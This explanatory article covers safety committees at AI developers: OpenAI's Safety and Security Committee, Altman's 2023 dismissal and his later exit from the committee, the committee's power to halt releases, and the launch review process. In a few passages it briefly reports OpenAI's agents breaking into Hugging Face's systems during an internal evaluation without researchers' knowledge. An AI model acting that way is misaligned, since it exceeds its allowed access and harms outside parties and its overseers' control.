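# Departures from the safety and security committees of AI developers, and what they show about internal oversight

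## What is a safety committee at an AI developer?

A safety committee at an artificial intelligence (AI) developer is a group that the company assigns to oversee the risks of its most capable models. Some consist of directors, others of executives or outside experts, and their powers range from giving advice to delaying a product. The best known is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's board set it up in May 2024, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, left it that September, when OpenAI turned it into a committee of independent directors. The effect of a departure like his depends on the committee's place in the company.

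### Boards, management and committees

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts every corporation's affairs under the direction of a board. Directors rarely run the company day to day. They choose the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. They also approve strategy, monitor the executives' performance and replace them if necessary. Under the corporate governance principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, the board should also decide how much risk the company will accept and oversee how management handles it. According to *The Delaware Way*, an explainer on the state's Delaware Corporate Law website, directors owe the corporation and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care.

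Management means the chief executive and the other officers. Some countries keep them off the supervising body by having a supervisory board of non-executives oversee a management board of executives. American companies have a single board, and executives often sit on it, in which case the board is partly supervising its own members. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the chief executive and the president held two of the seven board seats when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

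Boards delegate some of their work to committees. Under Delaware law, a board committee consists of one or more directors and can use any of the board's powers that a board resolution or the company's bylaws grant it, except changing the bylaws and approving matters that need a stockholder vote. A committee may therefore be able to decide on the board's behalf or only to recommend, depending on the document that created it. OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could only make recommendations. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to it, including Altman, and five senior staff, including the chief scientist and the head of security.

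Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm, OpenAI Group PBC, are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The duty is loose because, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director satisfies it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so poor that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

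A public benefit corporation (PBC) lets its directors put safety ahead of profit. In a change of control, directors of an ordinary company generally must seek the highest price for stockholders. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that Delaware's Court of Chancery held that a PBC's directors have no duty to seek that price to the exclusion of the company's public purpose. But Anthropic concedes that PBC status does not make directors directly accountable to anyone except stockholders, so the public cannot make a PBC's board put safety first.

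### Why some committees exclude executives

The precedent for keeping executives off a committee is the audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts. Executives produce those accounts and investors judge executives by the results, so an executive on the committee would be reviewing their own work. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after a run of corporate scandals. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, then put the act's audit provisions into a rule, *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003). The SEC reasoned that managers face market pressure for short-term performance, that share-based pay can make the pressure worse, and that independent directors are better placed to assess the accounts objectively.

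The same reasoning applies to model launches. A chief executive is responsible for revenue and wants launches to happen on time. If he also sits on the committee that can delay a launch, he helps decide whether to overrule his own plans.

An "independent director" usually means one who is not an executive of the company, but the exact test varies between documents. Under the SEC's rule, an audit committee member may not take any consulting, advisory or other fee from the company beyond pay for serving as a director, and may not be an affiliate of the company (roughly, someone who controls it). The ban on fees also covers payments to a spouse, or to a law firm, consultancy or investment bank in which the member is a partner. The SEC left other commercial ties to the stock exchanges, so a director could pass its test and still do a good deal of business with the company.

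The rule applies only to listed companies and covers financial reporting, not model safety. A developer that keeps executives off its safety committee therefore does so by choice or because it has formally committed to a regulator to do so.

Excluding executives from a safety committee removes one conflict of interest, but it also makes the committee more dependent on what executives choose to pass on. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes this trade-off for bodies that oversee AI risk. Insiders get information more easily and understand how the company really works, but they find it hard to oppose management and have little protection if they try. Outsiders can be more independent, but they may take longer to learn what is going on.

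### Four kinds of body

News coverage uses the terms "safety board", "ethics board" and "safety committee" for bodies that have little in common. It helps to sort them by who appoints the members, whom they report to and whether their decisions bind the company.

| Kind of body | Who appoints the members | Whom it reports to | Do its decisions bind? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of directors | The full board, from its own members | The full board | Yes, as far as the board has lent it powers | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
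| Trust that elects directors | The sitting trustees, after the company's board chose the first ones | Nobody in the company; the trustees must follow the trust's purpose | Yes, on who fills its share of board seats | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Council of executives or other staff | Management | Management | Only if management goes along | Microsoft's AETHER Committee, as of 2023 |
| Outside advisory panel | Usually the company, at least at first | The company | No, unless a contract makes them binding | Axon's AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board, until 2022 |

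Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a special class of stock that lets its trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose new trustees in consultation with the company. The trust's influence over models is indirect, because the company and its board decide whether to release them.

A staff council is closer to the work but is the least secure kind of committee. Microsoft's AETHER Committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) had 20 members and advised the company's leadership when Schuett and his co-authors described it. They point out that senior management or the board can disband an internal body like this at any time, and that it depends on good relations with the people it advises.

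Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for the police, had an outside panel of eleven members. In 2022 it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the panel first, and nine members resigned. The panel had no power to block the plan, so its members could apply pressure mainly through publicity.

An outside body can have binding powers over a company. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, though in 2023 Schuett and colleagues could find no other ethics board with binding powers. Those powers are contractual, so the worst legal consequence for a company that defies such a board is liability for breach of contract.

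### How to judge such a body

Safety committees with similar names can differ in who can remove their members, what their companies must tell them, whether they have their own staff, whether they can stop a model's training as well as its release, and whether they report to the public.

Removal comes first because a member who can lose the seat over an unwelcome decision has a reason not to make one. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a stated cause, such as a breach of the body's code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. Delaware's default rule protects directors far less, since holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director with or without cause. The Delaware Code extends these rules to nonprofits, with allowances for their charters, which matters for OpenAI because its SSC is a committee of its nonprofit's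 board. Members of a board committee can lose the committee seat, which the board gives them, as well as their seat on the board itself. Short terms can create the same pressure without a formal removal. Trustees of the LTBT serve one-year terms, although their fellow trustees vote on the next term.

A safety committee's access to information is harder to secure than its members' tenure. A company can withhold facts, play them down, send them late or bury them in long documents, even unintentionally. Delaware law does little to make directors investigate, because it fully protects committee members who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers and employees. Audit committees get some information that does not pass through management, because the outside auditor must report to them directly and they must have a procedure for employees to raise concerns about the accounts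 anonymously. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) promised its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) briefings from company leadership on safety evaluations, along with "regular engagement" with the safety and security teams. The value of that engagement depends on whether staff can speak to the committee without their managers present. A committee member can also attend another board's meetings as a nonvoting observer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the SSC in September 2026, has that role on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

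How much a safety committee can check depends on its staff, time and money. Axon's panel had two official meetings a year, and the company paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. An outside group, the Policing Project, did the panel's research and drafted its reports. Meta's Oversight Board had an annual budget of $20 million, which Meta paid into a trust several years in advance so that it could not use the next payment as leverage. The SEC requires listed companies to fund their audit committees and to let them hire their own lawyers and advisers. A safety committee without similar resources has to accept the company's test results largely unchecked, however expert its members are.

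Most discussion of stopping a model concerns its release, which Schuett and colleagues also treat as one of the most important points at which to intervene. But the power to block a release does not cover a model that the company trains and uses only in-house. This gap has become more important. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) argued that AI systems may soon automate AI research itself, with each improvement in training yielding better automated researchers. This could happen inside a company before any customer saw the model. Raj also mentions a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge. A committee that can act only at launch would act too late to prevent such dangers.

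Public reporting varies considerably. Axon's panel published two annual reports. Meta's Oversight Board keeps its minutes private but has sometimes let reporters into meetings. Under the Delaware Code, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement on its public benefit at least every two years, but it has to make the statement public only if its charter or bylaws require it. Publication matters most for a body that can only advise, since public outcry may be its only way to put pressure on the company. It also lets outsiders judge a committee that has power. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and a committee that works entirely in private does not help anyone apply that standard.

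Good answers to all five questions would still not prove that a body makes models safer. The 2023 paper draws on about six boards and does not measure what any design achieved. It describes such boards as an extra layer of defence that could backfire if other teams rely on the board's review and do their own less thoroughly.

### Three kinds of departure

Fortune (2024) reported on 28 May that "several key members of the safety committee" had left OpenAI earlier that month, including cofounder Ilya Sutskever and safety researcher Jan Leike. Neither man could have been a member, because OpenAI's board formed the committee that same day, after both had left.

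Very different events are easy to confuse when reports of them all use the word "safety". Sometimes an executive leaves the safety committee but keeps their job at the company. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that Altman did this in September 2024. He continued to run OpenAI, while the committee lost a member whose decisions it was supposed to check.

When an independent member leaves, the developer has one fewer overseer. Sometimes the reason is public, as when Alessandro Acquisti announced on Twitter in 2019 that he was leaving Google's newly named outside council in protest at how Google had set it up. Often the reason is less clear. Terms run out, people take other jobs, and a Delaware director can resign at any time by written notice, with no legal duty to explain. A director can also give up a committee seat and stay on the board.

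Safety employees also leave AI developers. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", and said he had long disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control" (quoted in Raj). Resignations like these don't change who sits on an oversight body, but they can weaken it if the person who left was running the tests it relies on or would have told it when something was wrong.

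One person can fit two of these descriptions. For example, any of the five senior staff on OpenAI's first committee who quit the company would have left a job and an oversight seat on the same day.

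## Why did Sam Altman leave OpenAI's safety committee?

Altman left the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in September 2024, when OpenAI's board limited it to directors who did not work for the company. OpenAI gave no reason for his exit when it announced the change. The most likely reason is a conflict of interest, since he was responsible for the launches that the committee oversaw. Ten months earlier, the board had dismissed him from OpenAI, and he returned within five days. That episode is a large part of why people disagree about how much his exit from the committee mattered.

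### The dismissal of November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., governed all of OpenAI's activities, including the for-profit arm it had created in 2019. The nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked for OpenAI. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

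On 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. OpenAI (2023) announced that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would run the company while the board looked for a successor. The directors said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no examples. Brockman chaired the board, but the other directors left him out of the meeting. Fortune (2023) reported Brockman's account that the directors asked Altman to join a video call at noon, where Sutskever told him he was fired.

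The directors wanted Brockman to step down as chair but stay on as president, but he quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Pachocki returned to OpenAI and six months later was a member of the first Safety and Security Committee.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they needed executives and staff who would work without him. Murati soon tried to bring him back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg. Investors also strongly opposed the dismissal. Altman had his job back five days after he was dismissed,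 under a reorganised board.

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman did not get his board seat back at first. Sutskever had said that he regretted his part in the dismissal, and Fortune (2023) reported that he and Altman were still discussing how Sutskever could continue to work at OpenAI.

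Murati, who had testified that she had concerns about how Altman led the company, said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if he had not returned. Toner said in a deposition that Murati had been waiting to see which side would win, without realising that she was the one who would decide it. The board's strongest formal power failed because executives and staff refused to go along with its decision.

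### Was the dismissal about safety?

Altman's dismissal shows more about safety oversight if the directors acted because they thought his products were dangerous than if they had merely fallen out with him. In the first case, a body with a duty to oversee safety tried to overrule an executive and lost.

The new board commissioned an outside review, which Taylor and Summers oversaw. They chose the law firm WilmerHale after interviewing several candidates (OpenAI, 2023). The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents before OpenAI announced the end of the review in March 2024.

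The lawyers concluded that Altman was dismissed because his relationship with the old board had broken down. *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports their findings that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that nothing Altman had done required the board to fire him. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith but had not foreseen the instability that followed (OODA Loop, 2024). The lawyers also criticised the directors for firing Altman without first letting him respond to their concerns, according to *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board as law firm's review rips* (Gerut, 2024). The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his seat. It published a summary of the findings but not the report itself.

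Toner and McCauley defended their decision in a May 2024 article for the Economist, which BGR summarised. They wrote that several senior leaders had brought "grave concerns" to the board, including a belief that Altman had cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". On a TED podcast the same month, Toner said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that the four directors eventually "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

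One of her examples concerned a paper she co-wrote in October 2023, which presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She said that Altman was furious and lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, while they were already discussing whether to dismiss him.

OpenAI's new directors denied the allegations in the Economist article, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. Taylor answered Toner's podcast claims by repeating the review's conclusion that Altman's dismissal was not about product safety or security. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reports both his reply and a complaint from Toner and McCauley that OpenAI had not shown the review to its employees, the press or the public.

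The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The lawyers found that the directors acted out of distrust, not alarm about a particular product. Toner also describes distrust, partly over what Altman told the board about safety. Directors who cannot rely on the chief executive's reports have no good way to tell whether the company's safeguards work, even if no single model worries them. The review's conclusion may therefore be correct, but it does not show that safety oversight was working well. While the full report stays private, outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers investigated Toner's claim about safety processes or what they concluded about it.

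Some evidence for her claim came out in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. In a video deposition, Murati said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, which was separate from the SSC and reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Murati testified under oath, which counts in her evidence's favour, but she now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, and Musk also has a rival company.

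The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that, before the dismissal, Sutskever had gathered seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not run OpenAI. The messages are not public. On a call after the dismissal, directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception, and people on the call remembered him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall saying this but does not deny it, according to *OpenAI #16*, a newsletter by thezvi that discusses the article.

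In November 2026, Nilay Patel asked Toner on Decoder, a podcast from The Verge, whether she would vote the same way again. She said of course she would, and that the directors had known it would be painful. According to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), she also said that we are in a bad position if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She therefore favours structures that involve more people and points of view in decisions about AI. By that standard, a safety committee is worth having only if it can work when its members don't trust the chief executive.

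### The first committee, May to September 2024

The board created the SSC on 28 May 2024, less than three months after Altman regained his seat. OpenAI was under heavy criticism at the time. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its research on keeping highly capable AI under human control, had resigned that month, and the company had disbanded their team. It had also faced objections to exit agreements under which departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI said it had never enforced those terms and would remove them.

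OpenAI had also just begun to train its next frontier model, which it expected to be more capable than anything it had built. The committee's first task was to evaluate and further develop OpenAI's safety processes and safeguards over 90 days. It would then make recommendations to the full board, and OpenAI promised to publish an update on the ones it adopted.

Taylor chaired the committee, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The five staff members were Aleksander Madry, Lilian Weng, John Schulman, Matt Knight and Pachocki. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June when he became a director. OpenAI also said it would consult outside experts who were not committee members, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin.

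Critics objected that OpenAI's insiders were reviewing their own work, and the list of members supports their objection. Madry was head of preparedness, the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Weng ran safety systems, Schulman ran alignment science, and Knight ran security. The committee's first task was to evaluate the processes these people were responsible for. All five staff members worked for Altman, directly or through other managers, so any of them who thought a safeguard was inadequate would have had to say so in front of the chief executive.

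The arguments for including insiders on the committee support taking evidence from staff, but they do not explain why staff, let alone the chief executive, needed to be members. A 90-day review needs people who already know how the tests work and where they fall short, and the committee had to improve the safeguards as well as judge them. The committee could also only make recommendations, so the board had the final say.

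Outside pressure continued over the summer, giving OpenAI good reason to make its oversight look more independent. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, US senators told OpenAI that the public had to be able to trust its governance structure, safety testing, employment practices and cybersecurity, and asked for answers by 13 August. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation that could reach $150 billion, and Reuters reported that the deal might depend on a change to its corporate structure. There is no public evidence that the senators or the investors asked for Altman to leave the committee.

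### The change of 16 September 2024

The 90 days ended in late August, and the board then reviewed the committee's proposals. On 16 September OpenAI published them in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) and said that it was adopting all five:

1. **Establish independent governance for safety and security.** The SSC would become an oversight committee of independent directors.
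2. **Enhance security.** OpenAI would hire more people for round-the-clock security work, restrict access to information inside the company, and consider a centre where AI companies could share intelligence about threats.
3. **Be transparent about safety work.** It would look for more ways to explain that work, beyond the "system cards" in which it already described its models' capabilities and risks.
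4. **Collaborate with outside organisations.** It would seek more independent testing of its models and work with government bodies, including the American and British AI safety institutes.
5. **Unify its safety frameworks.** It would judge every launch against clearly defined criteria, in a single framework that the SSC would approve.

Apart from the new committee, much of this was work already under way or a promise to "explore" more of it. The first recommendation was the most concrete, and it changed the committee's membership immediately. The old committee could only advise, but OpenAI said that the new SSC, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns had been dealt with.

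| Person | Position at the time | First committee | New committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | No | Chair |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | From June 2024 | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Former Sony executive | Yes | Yes |
| Bret Taylor | Chair of OpenAI's board | Chair | No |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Yes | No |
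| Madry, Weng, Schulman, Knight and Pachocki | OpenAI staff | Yes | No |

Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, was the only new member. He had joined OpenAI's board in August. The other three had served on the first committee (ETCentric, *OpenAI Bestows Independent Oversight on Safety Committee*, 2024).

OpenAI named the new members in its post but did not mention Altman, so readers could tell he had left only by comparing the list with the one from May. TIME attributed his exit to the first recommendation, saying that he could not sit on an independent committee because he oversaw the company's business. Morris wrote that OpenAI had "seemingly" acted on concerns about conflicts of interest. Both explanations are plausible, but they came from reporters, not OpenAI.

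The known facts fit a planned reorganisation better than a quarrel. Altman sat on both the committee that proposed independent oversight and the board that adopted the proposal. He may have resisted in private, but neither OpenAI's post nor TIME's report mentions any objection. He also remained chief executive and a board member, which would be odd if his colleagues had lost confidence in him as they had in November 2023.

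Taylor also left the committee, though he was not an OpenAI executive, so a conflict of interest does not explain every exit. The board may have wanted its chair to judge the committee's advice without having helped to write it, or Taylor may have had enough other work. OpenAI did not explain his exit either.

### What became of the five staff members

At least one of the five had left OpenAI before the committee changed. Schulman, a cofounder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. He said he wanted to focus on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and return to hands-on technical work. He also said that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not why he left. He left Anthropic in early 2025 and joined Murati's Thinking Machines Lab.

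In July, less than two months after the committee's first day, OpenAI had moved Madry from his safety post leading the preparedness team to a role working on AI reasoning. Weng left OpenAI in November 2024, two months after the change, and cofounded Thinking Machines Lab. Knight and Pachocki stayed at OpenAI after the change, Pachocki as chief scientist.

Within six months of the committee's creation, three of its five staff members had left the safety jobs they held when OpenAI appointed them. None of the three is known to have left because of the committee. Their moves show a weakness in giving oversight seats to employees, because management can reassign them and rivals can hire them. A director's seat does not depend on a job at the company, but the committee of directors still needed someone to report test results to it. The people who knew most about OpenAI's safeguards in May had mostly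 moved on by the end of the year.

### How much did Altman's exit change?

After Nakasone joined the first committee, six of its ten members worked for OpenAI, including Altman, while none of the new committee's four members did. The new members could discuss delaying a launch without Altman, who was responsible for it, in the room, and without asking his subordinates to side against him. The committee gained the power to delay releases at the same time, so Altman's conflict of interest would have been a bigger problem on the new committee than on the old one.

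The new members were not obviously chosen for their loyalty to Altman. D'Angelo had voted to dismiss him in 2023, and served on the committee before and after the change. But Nakasone and Kolter joined the board after Altman had returned to it, so he was on the board that appointed them. How he voted on their appointments is not public.

Altman's departure from the committee arguably changed little, because he remained chief executive and a member of the board. Suppose OpenAI's tests reveal a dangerous capability shortly before a launch. Staff report the results to managers, who answer to Altman. Company leadership then briefs the SSC, which considers a delay. If Altman disagrees, he can make his case to the full board, where he has a vote and the committee's four members are only some of the directors. The board can also change the committee's powers or replace its members. Altman no longer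 has a say in the committee's decision, but he still has influence before and after it.

Altman's influence over what the committee hears probably matters more than his vote on the board. The other directors can outvote him, but it is much harder for them to correct for a test result that nobody has shown them. Toner complained that members of the old board could not believe what Altman told them, which would have been just as much of a problem if he had not been a director. Taking him off the SSC does not fix this unless the committee has other sources of information. The contact with safety staff that OpenAI promised could be one, if the staff can speak freely.

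Toner and McCauley objected more broadly, arguing in the Economist that even well-intentioned self-regulation becomes unenforceable without outside oversight, so governments had to regulate AI companies. TIME noted that OpenAI had tried independent oversight before the new committee, since the nonprofit's board was already responsible for holding the for-profit arm to its mission. At the time, OpenAI was lobbying against a California bill that would have required developers to have safety protocols, while more than 30 of its current and former employees supported it.

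The board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 is strong evidence that independence on paper can fail, but it is weaker evidence against the SSC than it first appears. The old board tried to remove a popular chief executive without warning and with almost no public explanation, and most of the staff threatened to leave. Holding back one model for a few weeks would be much less disruptive. Employees would keep their jobs and their chief executive, and investors would lose some time and revenue but not the company they had backed. The SSC may therefore find it easier to delay a model than the old board found it to dismiss Altman. But its members would also know that, of the four directors who voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

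## What can OpenAI's committee do, and how independent is it?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop the company from releasing a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. It is less clear whether the committee can stop OpenAI from training a model or using it in-house. None of the committee's five members works for OpenAI, but three also sit on the board of the for-profit company they oversee. The committee has no known staff of its own and relies heavily on the for-profit company's managers for information.

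### The power to halt a release

When OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024, it wrote in a blog post that the committee would, "along with the full board", oversee launches and have "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". Because this was a blog post, the company could have changed the policy later.

The power gained legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 because under state law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, it kept the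 nonprofit in charge. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC.

Both attorneys general attached very similar conditions. Bonta's are in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025), and Jennings's are in a Statement of No Objection from the same year, which her office summarised in its press release.

Under the California memorandum, the SSC can require mitigation measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

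The SSC is a committee of the Foundation, so it needs some legal authority over the PBC, the separate company that carries out launches. The memorandum requires the Foundation and the PBC to sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

The memoranda also bar OpenAI's directors from considering stockholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security issues. They may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The rule covers the PBC's board as well as the members of the SSC. A director who voted to release a risky model because a delay would cost too much would break this rule, although that motive would be difficult to prove.

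### Does the committee have the final say?

Accounts of the SSC's power differ. The 2024 post mentioned the full board, while Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* gives the committee "final authority" over the release of new models.

The 2024 wording could mean that the SSC needed the board's agreement to delay a model, or that either could do it alone. OpenAI's later documents support the second reading. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) gave the SSC the authority to delay a release and did not mention the board. The California memorandum also gives this authority to the SSC alone, and describes it as authority the SSC already had.

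The committee can stop a launch without a vote of the full board, and neither OpenAI's management nor the PBC's board may release the model over its objection. But "final authority" overstates the committee's position, because the Foundation's board can withdraw its veto. The committee's authority comes from a written consent that the board adopted on 15 September 2024, the day before the public announcement.

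Under the California memorandum, the Foundation must notify the attorney general before the board makes any material change to the SSC's authority, but it does not need his permission. The memorandum sets no minimum period for this notice, although it requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in who controls the PBC or in its mission. It also leaves open whether the board could reverse a single SSC decision without changing the committee's powers.

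The written consent and the contract between the Foundation and the PBC might answer this question. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose authors work for two advocacy groups, has asked OpenAI to publish the consent and the relevant parts of the contract.

### Does the power reach training and internal use?

Power over releases alone would not have prevented the July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation.

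The memoranda clearly allow the SSC to oversee work on unreleased models. Its task includes "overseeing and reviewing" the safety and security processes for "model development and deployment", and training is part of development. But the only kind of stop the memoranda mention is halting a release.

There is a good argument that the committee can stop training too. The California memorandum does not limit "mitigation measures" to released models, and the approval right covers the PBC's safety and security actions in development as well as deployment, which would seem to include training a dangerous model without adequate containment. The company could reply that halting a release is the most drastic measure listed, so the committee cannot order anything more drastic, such as ending an expensive training run. The broader reading fits the text better, because an approval right that never applied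 before release would add little to the power to halt a release. But, as Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, covers training and internal use. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

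Under the framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them. The framework also applies to significant agents that OpenAI uses only in-house. OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions under the framework, while the SSC "provides oversight" of them.

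This version of the framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One reason was Astra, a model that OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described as possibly Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had intended to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complains that the company instead had to improvise safeguards for Astra.

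In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to customers. The company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with its internal advisory group and overseen by the SSC. The committee's oversight can therefore cover training and internal use, but the word "may" means OpenAI has not committed to having the committee examine any particular model.

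OpenAI also has a narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which it wrote to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain notes that under the California law, a developer that breaks its own policy can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the Frontier Governance Framework mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys externally. It omits OpenAI's most demanding promise about training, which is to stop developing a model that reaches Critical, so the state cannot use that law to enforce the promise.

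### How a launch decision works

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that may be good enough at hacking to reach the High level in its Preparedness Framework. Under that framework and the 2025 memoranda, the decision would go roughly as follows.

1. **Testing.** OpenAI's staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report. At this point the staff and their managers control the information, because they choose the tests and write up the results.
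2. **The SAG's advice.** The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can find that the model has reached High, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation. For a High model it also reviews a Safeguards Report, which covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards. It may consult outside experts but does not have to. It controls the advice that management receives.
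3. **Management's decision.** The SAG's guidance goes to OpenAI's leadership "for final decisions", in the words of OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Leaders can approve or reject it. They now have the test results, the advice and a good idea of what a delay would cost.
4. **The SSC's briefing.** Company leadership briefs the SSC on the safety evaluations for major releases, so the people who want to launch the model also present the evidence to the committee. The SSC can compare their account with what it hears from the safety and security teams.
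5. **Any overruling.** The SSC can let the launch go ahead, require more safeguards or halt it. If management disagrees, it can appeal to the Foundation's board, which could change the committee's powers after notifying the attorney general. The public then depends on OpenAI's own account. The company promises to publish its reasons for major deployments but can redact or summarise them.

Some models may not reach the fourth step. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG decides, and OpenAI promised the SSC briefings only on "major" releases. If the company underestimates a model, the SSC may hear little about it until something goes wrong.

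The SSC could protect itself by asking for the original reports as well as a briefing. OpenAI documents the reports that go to the SAG and the group's decisions and reasoning, so a committee member could check whether management had rejected the SAG's advice. Employees can also request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. They can report suspected violations through the company's policy on raising concerns.

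Even with full information, the committee would have few firm rules to apply. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, calls the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but "underspecified", and objects that the sections on safeguards set no standard for how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

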